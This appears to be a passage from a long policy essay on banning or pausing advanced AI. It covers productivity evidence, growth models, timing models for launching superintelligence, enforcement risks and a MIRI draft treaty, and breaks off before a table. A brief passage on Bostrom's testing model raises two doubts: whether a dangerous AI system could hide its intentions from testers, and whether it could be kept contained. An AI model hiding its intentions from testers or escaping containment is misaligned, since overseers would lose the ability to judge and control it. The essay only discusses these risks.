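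Software is the best place to look for AI's actual effects, because programmers adopted it early and leave records of their work. The first careful evidence came from a trial in early 2025 by METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The tools have improved much since then, and programmers now use them far more. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on the work of about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of the functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) that Americans publish in the language Python.

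Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software development from the first lines of code to the finished product. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when each developer used AI. They compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40%. Adding assistants that write code in conversation with the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

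The increase in software released to the public was much smaller than the increase in coding. According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. App stores received more new apps, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, meaning that one is a poor substitute for the other. As a rough illustration, suppose that coding and human work count equally in a finished product. Doubling the amount of code would then raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because the amount of human work would not have changed.

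These results suggest that the systems people already use, most of which would stay legal under the main proposals, help the economy without transforming it. They are little evidence about the systems a ban would forbid. By definition, advanced AI could also do most of the deciding, checking and releasing, so the bottleneck that limited a 180% gain to 30% might largely disappear, though customers would still have no more time to use the apps.

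### Growing under a ban

A ban leaves several other ways to raise research effort. The formula gives rough estimates for some of them, again with β at 3 and growth starting at 1%.

Narrow AI is the closest substitute. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins. Laboratories used to take months or years to determine a single one. If tools of this kind made researchers ten times as effective overall and then stopped improving, productivity would reach 3.14 in a century instead of 1.59. Even if the number of researchers then fell by 1% a year, the ceiling would be 3.14. Such a large gain would require tools for nearly every step of research, since the slowest step sets the pace here too. A one-time improvement in tools would also raise only the level that productivity eventually reaches, and growth would still fade unless the tools kept getting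 better.

Poorer countries could supply many more researchers. UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time researchers in the world in 2018. At the European Union's rate that year, about 4,000 per million people, the world would have more than 30 million. Jones wrote of the "new Einsteins" the world has missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women out of invention. With research effort four times today's, productivity would reach 2.35 after a century. China has shown that a large country can expand its research workforce this way in a few decades. Whether other countries do the same does not depend on a ban.

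Poorer countries can grow for a long time without any new ideas. World output per person is less than a third of the American level, even after adjusting for lower prices, so it would more than triple if every other country caught up with the United States as it is now. This is far from certain, because many countries have failed to catch up for reasons other than a lack of inventions, such as war and bad government. But anyone who predicts that a ban would make the whole world stagnate within a century has to explain why catching up would stop too.

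Higher fertility is the most direct answer to Jones's problem and perhaps the hardest to bring about. South Korea spent more than $200 billion from 2006 to encourage births, but its fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023. Over centuries, the decline in fertility could reverse by itself. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jewish women in Israel, who have had more than seven children each in recent decades. If such groups keep having many children, they will make up a growing share of the population. That would not help soon, and a group with many children does not necessarily produce many scientists. Medicine is another possible answer, since a population could grow with few births if people seldom died.

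Human enhancement would raise the ability of researchers rather than their number. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have embryos tested for genes linked to intelligence, but in 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing the highest-scoring embryo would add only about 2.5 IQ points compared with the average one. Larger gains would probably need gene editing, which many countries forbid, or selection over several generations. Either would take at least 25 years to produce a working scientist. That is too slow to matter for a ten-year pause, but several generations would grow up during a ban long enough to cause stagnation.

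None of these would match what advanced AI might add if Barnett's tenfold acceleration is right, but avoiding stagnation only requires keeping growth noticeably above zero. Two or three of them together could plausibly do that for a century or two. After that, growth in the model requires either a growing population or tools that improve without limit, and it is not clear that narrow tools can.

### How long could stagnation last?

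The philosopher William MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation. He relies on the same evidence as Jones, that ideas are getting harder to find and that populations will shrink. He treats AI that can do research as a leading way to avoid stagnation. His chapter is therefore a fair guide to what a permanent ban might risk, although a ban is not its subject.

MacAskill worries less about lost income than about civilisation getting stuck at a dangerous stage. It might know how to engineer plagues but not yet how to defend itself against them, and the longer it stayed at that stage, the more likely a catastrophe would become. He also argues that stagnation could last a very long time. Even if it had a 90% chance of ending within a couple of centuries and only a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years, its expected length would be more than 1,000 years.

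The figure of 1,180 years is calculated correctly (0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 10,000), but 1,000 of those years come from the 10% chance, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether 10% is a sensible figure. For stagnation to last 10,000 years, every country would have to keep the ban for twice as long as writing has existed, no group with large families could come to outnumber the rest, and nobody could find another way to improve research. MacAskill notes that scientific golden ages, such as those of the medieval Islamic world and Song China, ended, but other societies later started again. He fears that today's more uniform world has fewer independent chances to restart. A global ban would add to that uniformity, so his worry is more reasonable under a ban than in general.

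Readers of Alexander's post doubted that decline was likely. One checked the links he had cited as evidence and found that most described slowing progress or long-standing troubles in rich countries. Cost disease, for instance, has accompanied 200 years of growth. Another reader added that growth causes cost disease, which occurs when some industries improve faster than others. The two readers showed that a slowdown is different from a collapse, though not that growth will continue. In the idea-based models, a collapse occurs only if people lose knowledge they once had. Jones considers this case and finds that living standards would fall if knowledge decayed at a constant rate while the population shrank.

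The models don't include political power, so they can't show whether a stagnant society would come under elite control. In Italy, which offers a small test, output per person was about the same in 2019 as in 2000, and voters repeatedly replaced their governments during that time. A stagnant world might be harsher, because Italy belonged to the European Union and could trade with countries that were still growing. But anyone who expects a ban to lead to tyranny through poverty needs to explain why people elsewhere would lose the power to remove their rulers when Italians did not.

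## Models that weigh delay against catastrophe

A ban on advanced AI could greatly reduce economic growth and still be worthwhile if it prevented human extinction. Philosophers and economists have built models that weigh the lost growth against the risk of extinction. Their answers range from launching superintelligence now to waiting for millions of years. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about whether people who don't exist yet should count and how much longer people would live if AI went well.

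### If every possible person counts

Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) considers how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies. By his conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the nearby ones loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Bostrom still concluded that preventing extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

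In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom classed permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. By permanent stagnation he meant that humanity survives but never comes close to the highest level of technology it could reach. An economy could grow for centuries and still stagnate in this sense. If reaching that level requires superintelligence, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe by this definition, even if everyone under it lived comfortably.

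The argument therefore supports a long pause but not a permanent ban. Suppose a full future lasts a billion years and is worth 100. Launching superintelligence with a 50% chance of extinction is then worth 50 on average. A 1,000-year pause reduces the value of the future by 0.0001, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk even slightly. A permanent ban is worth close to nothing, so someone who accepts the argument should prefer a launch with a 90% chance of extinction, which is worth 10. But if people repealed the ban after 10,000 years, it would have been only a long pause, and the loss would be 0.001.

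Waiting is riskier if something else might destroy civilisation in the meantime. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this danger against the one-off risk of launching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the same as advanced AI). The best time to launch is when the annual percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch has fallen to the annual chance that another danger ends civilisation. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. The best delay is then about 38 years, and the AI risk at launch is about 1%.

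Scott Alexander's estimates support a much shorter wait. He puts the AI risk at 20% and the chance of a grim century without AI at 50%. If the AI risk falls from that level by 10% a year, and a grim century means permanent ruin, the best delay is about 11 years. The best delay on his view is probably longer, because some of the damage from a grim century would be recoverable.

Critics dispute that counting future people justifies delaying AI. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* objects to evaluating AI with a special framework because of its link to extinction, when ordinary tools are used to evaluate housing, medicine and even war. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* argues that an asteroid that killed everyone would leave the universe empty, whereas an AI that replaced humanity could settle other planets. Anyone who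 wants to maximise total welfare therefore has to explain why a future of machines would be worth less than a human one. One possible answer is that the machines would feel nothing, but nobody knows whether that is true.

### Consumption against survival

Charles Jones, whose growth models supported part of Alexander's forecast, asked in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024) how much extinction risk is worth taking for faster growth. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A planner decides how many years to use AI before switching it off forever. Nothing else produces growth in this example, so switching AI off means stagnation.

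The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and if γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Jones also assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year, which is close to the figure implied by what Americans pay to avoid danger.

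The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, because the growth rate with AI is ten times the annual risk of extinction. Economists use values of 1, 2 and 3 for γ. If γ is 1, the planner stops after 40 years, with consumption up 55-fold and a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after about four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years.

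With γ at 2 or more, the planner therefore chooses stagnation at a standard of living that many people already exceed. Even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, so no growth rate could justify more than a 14% chance of extinction. Growth from other sources would make giving up AI even easier. If people value extra income this little, the argument that a ban costs too much income is weak.

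Longer lives don't lose value in the same way. A second century of healthy life might be worth nearly as much as the first, and AI that prevents ordinary deaths would save lives, which are also what extinction would destroy. In Jones's model, the planner accepts a much larger risk of extinction if AI also lowers the death rate.

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell offer a different reason for speed in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024), which builds on a 2020 paper by Aschenbrenner. In their model, technology raises both consumption and the yearly risk of catastrophe, but people can give up some consumption to buy safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Faster growth may make the peak higher, but it gets people past it sooner.

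For example, suppose a civilisation faces a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year until it becomes rich enough to protect itself. If that takes 200 years, the chance of a catastrophe is 63%. If growth is twice as fast and it takes 100 years, the chance is 39%. If growth stops before the civilisation is rich enough, a catastrophe is almost certain eventually, which is MacAskill's worry about stagnation.

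This is a serious argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that faster AI development is safer. It applies to dangers that accumulate over time, such as the yearly risk of nuclear war. If the main danger comes from launching the first superintelligence, launching it sooner doesn't reduce that danger and may increase it by leaving less time for safety research. The model also treats technology as a single quantity. A government could restrict AI while encouraging vaccines and pandemic monitoring, which might shorten the dangerous period without adding the risk from AI.

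### The 97% threshold

"Astronomical Waste" had already noted that anyone who cares only about people now alive has more reason to hurry, since those people might live long enough to benefit. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), Bostrom calculates how much more. He adopts the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

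His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he gives the average living person 40 more years. If it succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average before an accident or something else killed them. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

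(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If a successful launch extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, it would fall to 33%.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the risk could also represent the share of humanity expected to die. One reader used this to restate the bargain as killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The arithmetic is the same, and the reader's version is better in one way, because some 250 million survivors could have descendants, while the original gamble would probably leave nobody. Yet almost everyone would find the reader's version monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model does not show a 97% risk to be acceptable, only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that. He also argued that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance,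 and that a lottery would leave some people with far more life than others. His distinction is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that average life expectancy can't settle the matter by itself.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows for a delay of t years, during which safety research reduces the risk. The average person can then expect to live this many more years:

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

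Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which that risk falls. The part before the plus sign is the time people live during the wait. The part after it multiplies the share of people who survive the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the years they would gain. The total is highest when the delay is

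t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, so that r = −ln(0.9) ≈ 0.105. Then p₀(m₀ + r) is 0.0652 and m₀ − m₁ is 0.0243. Their ratio is 2.68, which has a natural logarithm of 0.987. Dividing that by r gives a delay of about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to 19%, and 21% of the people alive at the start have died.

The best time to launch is when another year of safety research would save fewer expected years of life than would be lost to deaths during that year. With these death rates and this rate of progress, that happens when the risk falls to 19%, wherever it started. If it starts at 80%, the wait is about 14 years, and if it starts at 20%, about eight months.

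Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the 50% risk of catastrophe halves every year, the best delay is under four years, because the safety work is soon done. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting saves too few lives to make up for the deaths during the delay, so it is best to launch at once.

The model's death rate is too high for the near future. A rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year, but the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. He chose 2.5% because it gives the right average lifespan if the rate never changes, but real death rates are low for most people now and rise as they age. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short delay. With a death rate of 1%, which allows for some ageing, the best delay in the 50% example is about 17 years,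 and the risk at launch is about 8%.

### If the pause never ends

A pause might become permanent, and Bostrom's formula gives a way to estimate how much that possibility matters. The calculations below use his formula, but he did not publish them. In the 50% example, launching at once gives the average person 700 expected years (half of 1,400). The best pause gives about 910, and a permanent ban gives 40. If q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent, pausing is better than launching at once when

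(1 − q) × 910 + q × 40 > 700

That is true when q is below about 24%. At a 1% death rate, the best pause gives about 1,100 years, and the limit on q rises to about 38%.

The limit also depends on how long people would live after a successful launch. The table keeps the original 2.5% annual death rate and the 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year. Under a permanent ban, people would live another 40 years on average in every row.

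| Life expectancy after success | Length of best pause | Expected years if launched at once | Expected years with best pause | Chance of permanence that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 19.5 years | 30 | 50 | None |
| 100 years | 13.9 years | 50 | 74 | 71% |
| 200 years | 11.2 years | 100 | 138 | 39% |
| 1,400 years | 9.4 years | 700 | 910 | 24% |
| 10,000 years | 9.1 years | 5,000 | 6,450 | 23% |

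In the top row, even a permanent pause is better than launching at once. At the bottom of the table, making life after the launch even longer changes almost nothing. The worry about a permanent pause is therefore much stronger for people who expect superintelligence to add centuries to their lives than for those who expect it to add a few decades.

The starting risk matters at least as much. If it is 20%, as Alexander thinks, the best pause adds less than one expected year, and a 0.1% chance that the pause becomes permanent cancels the benefit. At the 1% death rate, it takes a chance of about 6% to do so. If the starting risk is 80%, the pause is worthwhile unless its chance of becoming permanent exceeds about 69%, even at the original death rate.

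In this model, a pause that governments keep renewing can do harm even if it eventually ends. In the 50% example, any pause shorter than about 28 years is better than launching at once. A 50-year pause gives about 430 expected years, well below the 700 from launching at once, because most people now alive would die before it ended. Barnett's 10% to 50% chance of indefinite restrictions can't simply replace q, because many such restrictions would eventually end, some soon enough to do more good than harm.

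Bostrom suggests two reasons why people might keep putting off a launch. They may dread an immediate danger far more than a distant one, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps hesitating at the edge. Or the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, which gives them good reason to wait. His formula implies that, in the 50% example, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left nearly 13 years. He thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless delay, and worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body that can set the date as it likes.

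One reader thought the model would cause endless delay, because people could repeat the calculation every year and get the same answer. That would happen only if safety research had made no progress. If the risk falls as expected, someone who repeats the calculation after three years will find that the remaining wait is three years shorter.

### Discounting, testing and other medicine

Most people care more about the next decade of their lives than about a decade a thousand years from now. If they value each year 3% less than the one before it, 1,400 expected years are worth about as much as 33 years at today's value, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking to avoid a permanent ban then falls from 97% to 44%. In the 50% example, Bostrom finds that the best delay rises only from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting therefore has little effect on how long a pause should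 last, but it can reverse the choice between launching now and never launching.

A better life after the launch has the opposite effect. If each year after it is twice as good as a year now, the 44% threshold rises to 72%, and the best delay falls to 6.7 years. If people are also averse to gambling with their lives, by an amount Bostrom takes from studies of health choices, the best delay rises to 8.4 years.

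Bostrom also considers when to pause. He expects safety research to move fastest once researchers have an actual AGI to study, and then to slow down as they solve the easier problems. In most of his examples, the best plan is to reach AGI and then wait a few months or years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban on development would rule out this plan, because researchers would have no finished system to study. But the plan works only if developers can keep a dangerous system contained while they study it, and if competitors or governments let them wait. People who doubt either condition have a reason to stop earlier.

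In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the AGI is, and engineers test it each time they cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This version represents the conditional bans that campaigners propose better than any fixed delay does, but it assumes that a dangerous system can't hide its intentions from the testers. Barnett doubts this assumption. Bostrom notes that testing is of little use if the people in charge won't act on the results.

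Narrow AI and ordinary medicine play only a small part in the models. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would make it sensible to wait much longer. He suggests that it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years if people became confident that such a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Some readers complained that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is without superintelligence. That estimate matters for the proposals of 2026, most of which would leave medical AI legal. The more progress medical AI makes, the longer people can expect to live under a ban, and the less they lose by waiting.

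### Future generations and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, long influenced by Bostrom's work on extinction, found the 2026 paper alarming. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about apart from their own well-being. He suspects that a typical person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also fears that policymakers will treat the results as advice to hurry, while Bostrom can answer that he was only exploring one ethical view.

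Bostrom had given a similar answer to readers who raised such points. He said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it could be part of a fuller view and is therefore worth studying by itself. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their living citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live, since they spend far more on the present than on preventing climate change. That may be true, but governments can care less about future people and still care whether there are any. One reader replied by imagining that everyone alive became infertile but was otherwise happy. Most politicians would call this a catastrophe, but on a strict person-affecting view it would hardly matter.

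Another reader of Bostrom's paper applied his formula to people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait grows from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The short delays in the paper therefore depend on people giving future generations almost no weight.

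People who give future generations full weight can tolerate a greater chance that the pause becomes permanent. With the 50% starting risk and the 0.1% yearly danger from other causes, they should prefer a 38-year pause to an immediate launch as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 48%. With a 20% starting risk, the limit is about 17%. They still have reason to worry that the pause might never end, because in their view a permanent ban loses almost everything.

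Häggström also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told a reader that you can work out what is in a patient's interest without deciding who has the right to choose the operation. The surgery analogy is weaker here than he suggests, because a patient who refuses surgery mainly affects himself, while whoever launches superintelligence takes the risk on behalf of everyone, including people who would have refused.

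None of these models measures political power. One reader objected that Bostrom compares only a normal life, a very long life and death, and omits the possibility that AI might obey a few powerful people and leave everyone else in inescapable servitude. The models also count 40 years under a ban the same whether the government is free or tyrannical. Accounting for tyranny under the ban would barely change the break-even calculation. If life under a permanent ban were half as good, the 40 years would count as 20, but the 24% limit would fall by only about half a percentage point because 1,400 years of life outweigh almost everything else. The calculation therefore can't show whether a ban would lead to rule by an elite or how bad that would be.

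## Whether enforcing a ban would concentrate power

A ban on advanced AI gives some people the job of stopping everyone else from building it. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that this job would keep growing, and that a ban would probably need a worldwide police state to last more than a few decades. He admitted that this was uncertain and did not claim that campaigners for a pause wanted such a state. Nora Belrose made the same objection. She thought governments were unlikely ever to agree on a global pause, and that if they did, the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent tyranny too likely.

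### Why enforcement might have to spread

Barnett first argued that if AI can replace human workers, a country that breaks a ban while others obey it would gain an enormous supply of labour. He thought such a country might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments already fail to suppress tax havens, even though most governments would benefit from doing so, because any one country can attract money by keeping its taxes low. The gain from breaking an AI ban would be far larger, and some countries might join the ban only if others threatened them with war.

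Training gets cheaper every year. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence does not inherently require a data centre. Based on the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, Barnett reckoned that training a human-level system might eventually take only 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. Inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would later have to check university clusters, then offices and finally homes.

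The last step extends enforcement from machines to people. Much of the progress in algorithms comes from small experiments and from papers that anyone can read. To stop that progress, the authorities would have to monitor researchers and suppress what most people consider free speech. Barnett also thought the damage could outlast the ban. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after the end of communist rule.

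The comparison with tax havens is incomplete because a tax haven takes revenue from its neighbours at little risk to itself, whereas a country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger its own people too. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat. Belrose doubted that every government could be persuaded of the danger, and one that thought it small would still focus mainly on the reward.

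### How quickly a ban would wear out

In Barnett's example, an international ban makes computer hardware 1,000% more expensive, or eleven times its previous price. The price of computation has halved about every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, the price would return to its old level after about three and a half halvings, which would take between seven and just over ten years.

Better algorithms shorten this period. If hardware prices halve every h years, and the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of a each year, the cost returns to its old level after

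t = ln 11 / (ln a + ln 2 / h)

years. The best-known estimate of a comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model of a given ability had fallen about threefold a year. At that rate the elevenfold rise would last less than two years.

Newer estimates differ widely. Hans Gundlach and colleagues concluded in "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025) that most of the gain came from adopting the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer helps most in large training runs. The other improvements they could identify added up to less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year. This suggests that anyone who has to train on a small scale to avoid detection would progress more slowly.

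Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, got a much higher figure in December 2025. Using models from 2023 to 2025, he estimated that the computation needed to match an earlier model had fallen by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, though he warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. Some of that decline probably comes from training small models on the answers of larger ones, which would help less once nobody was building larger ones.

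The table applies the formula to Barnett's elevenfold price rise. The last two rows cover cases in which progress in algorithms slows sharply or stops and hardware progress also falls to a tenth of its usual speed. Jeffrey Heninger's argument about money and talent leaving suggests that progress in algorithms might slow or stop in this way.

| Hardware prices halve every | Computation needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until the cost is back to its old level |
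|---|---|---|
| 2–3 years | 1 (no progress) | 7–10 |
| 2–3 years | 1.5 | 3–4 |
| 2–3 years | 3 | Under 2 |
| 20–30 years | 1.12 (a tenth of the usual speed) | 17–18 |
| 20–30 years | 1 (no progress) | 69–104 |

A ban meant to last a century would therefore have to almost stop progress in both chips and algorithms. This is the strongest part of Barnett's case. But returning computation to its old price would not make advanced AI affordable for everyone, because only a few companies could afford the largest training runs before the price rose. Inspectors would also still be needed, whatever the price of computation.

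### Surveillance and world government

Nick Bostrom had raised the same problem for dangerous inventions in general. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, physics might have allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass.

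Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make devastation very likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world where police can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make every country cooperate, and human motives vary so much that somebody would use a devastating weapon. He claims only that the hypothesis deserves to be taken seriously, not that it is true.

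Barnett illustrated what a long AI ban might require with a system Bostrom imagined for watching everybody. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record all the time. Software scans the recordings and passes suspicious ones to "freedom officers", who can send the police or a drone.

The freedom tag is meant for a threat that one person could create at home with ordinary materials. As long as advanced AI requires thousands of specialised chips, few people could build it, and they would be comparatively easy to find. Barnett's fear depends on advanced AI no longer requiring so many chips.

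The economist Bryan Caplan was more worried about world government than about surveillance itself. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), he asked why the twentieth century's totalitarian states had not lasted. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed after their founding leaders died and successors with less faith in the system took over. The example of richer, freer countries helped to weaken that faith. A totalitarian world government would have no such countries to compete with.

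Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. He lowered the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. He also warned that exaggerated fear of some other catastrophe might persuade people to create a world government. His numbers are guesses, but the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how much he thought the risk depended on having several independent states. By his reasoning, a ban that the United States and China enforce while remaining rivals would be far less dangerous than one enforced by a single world authority with its own army.

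### Three ways to pause

In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This requires no new regulator or inspectors and gives nobody new powers, but it lasts only until a competitor catches up, and Bostrom thinks any current lead amounts to a few months.

The second is a moratorium imposed by one government, which can last much longer. It carries a greater risk of the military taking over AI and of a "self-coup", in which leaders already in office seize powers they are not entitled to. Bostrom thinks such a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopt it for technical reasons. Belrose expected it to create enemies abroad as well, because countries that had paused might be tempted to attack others that were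 approaching dangerous AI.

The third is an international prohibition. If it covers governments as well as companies, and inspectors can verify it, it could prevent the secret military projects that a national moratorium might encourage. But AI development could not continue anywhere else, so the ban would be more likely to become permanent, and the enforcement system might gradually become totalitarian. Looser enforcement would reduce that danger, but uncooperative states and secret programmes would then continue the work. Bostrom also mentions a more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

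Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could backfire. A recession might make people see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. AI companies and officials might unite against researchers who warn of danger. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that they needed. A pause might also last just long enough for dangerous systems to become able to run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control them. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

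### The national-security exemption

A ban would lead most directly to rule by an elite if it exempted national security. If companies had to stop and the armed forces did not, researchers and chips would move into classified programmes. Legislators, judges and journalists would see less of the work than when companies did it, and the people in charge would eventually have systems that no one else in the country could legally build. Bostrom expects such an exemption to increase the risk of an AI-assisted coup and to shift the work towards destructive uses, perhaps with less competent safety research.

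This route requires only an exemption of the kind governments routinely add to their laws, not a world government or inspectors in private homes. For example, the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI without banning advanced systems, exempts systems used solely for military, defence or national-security purposes.

An exemption would not by itself give an elite control, because soldiers, judges and voters could resist officials who used the technology against the constitution. Rival countries would probably continue their own programmes, which would limit what the exempt government could do to the rest of the world. But those programmes would not protect that government's own citizens, and the competition would give it a reason to keep the exemption.

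Legislators could prevent this by applying the ban to the state itself. That might be hard for one country to do alone, because its military leaders would point out that foreign armies faced no such restriction. An international agreement that bound every major military would remove that argument.

### A draft treaty

MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other countries could join. The researchers describe its numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. Each government would promise not to train forbidden systems and to stop people under its authority from training them. The draft has no general exemption for national security.

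The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Sanders and Casar's proposed pause begins at ten times that level, and some openly available models from 2025 exceeded the treaty's limit. Barnett thought 10²⁴ operations might one day be enough for a human-level system. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and smaller ones would be free of controls. People could keep using models trained before the treaty, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

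Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect ordinary home computers. At a realistic pace, 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Governments would not have to own the chips, and people whose clusters had to move could use them remotely.

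Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. Their figures for 16 chips imply that a hidden cluster of 1,000 could complete a training run at the legal limit in about 12 days. A run 100 times larger would take the same cluster more than three years. A state could therefore cheat on a small scale without much trouble, but a secret project on the largest scale would need either a long time or a facility that rivals would probably notice.

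Without limits on research, the 16-chip rule would not stay effective for long. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts one H100 at three to ten times the power of most home computers. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then in about three and a half to five years one home computer could do the work that now takes 16 H100s. At 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 10 to 12 years. Both estimates assume that home computers don't improve.

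Scher and colleagues accept this part of Barnett's argument. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they think it would be wrong to do so. Instead, they would have governments control or forbid research on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways to split training among scattered machines. Research on narrow systems for medicine, science and industry would stay legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. Authorities would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

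This would be far less surveillance than a freedom tag for everyone, but it would still restrict free inquiry. One precedent MIRI cites is a 1946 American law that makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. The number of people being watched might also grow. Learning computer science is easier than making a bomb, and a student who needs only a laptop is harder to identify than a physicist who needs uranium. If algorithms kept improving despite the restrictions, the authorities would have to watch more people or let the ban fail.

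### Who could remove the enforcers?

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. A technical body under a Director-General would do most of the daily work. The table shows how the draft distributes the main powers.

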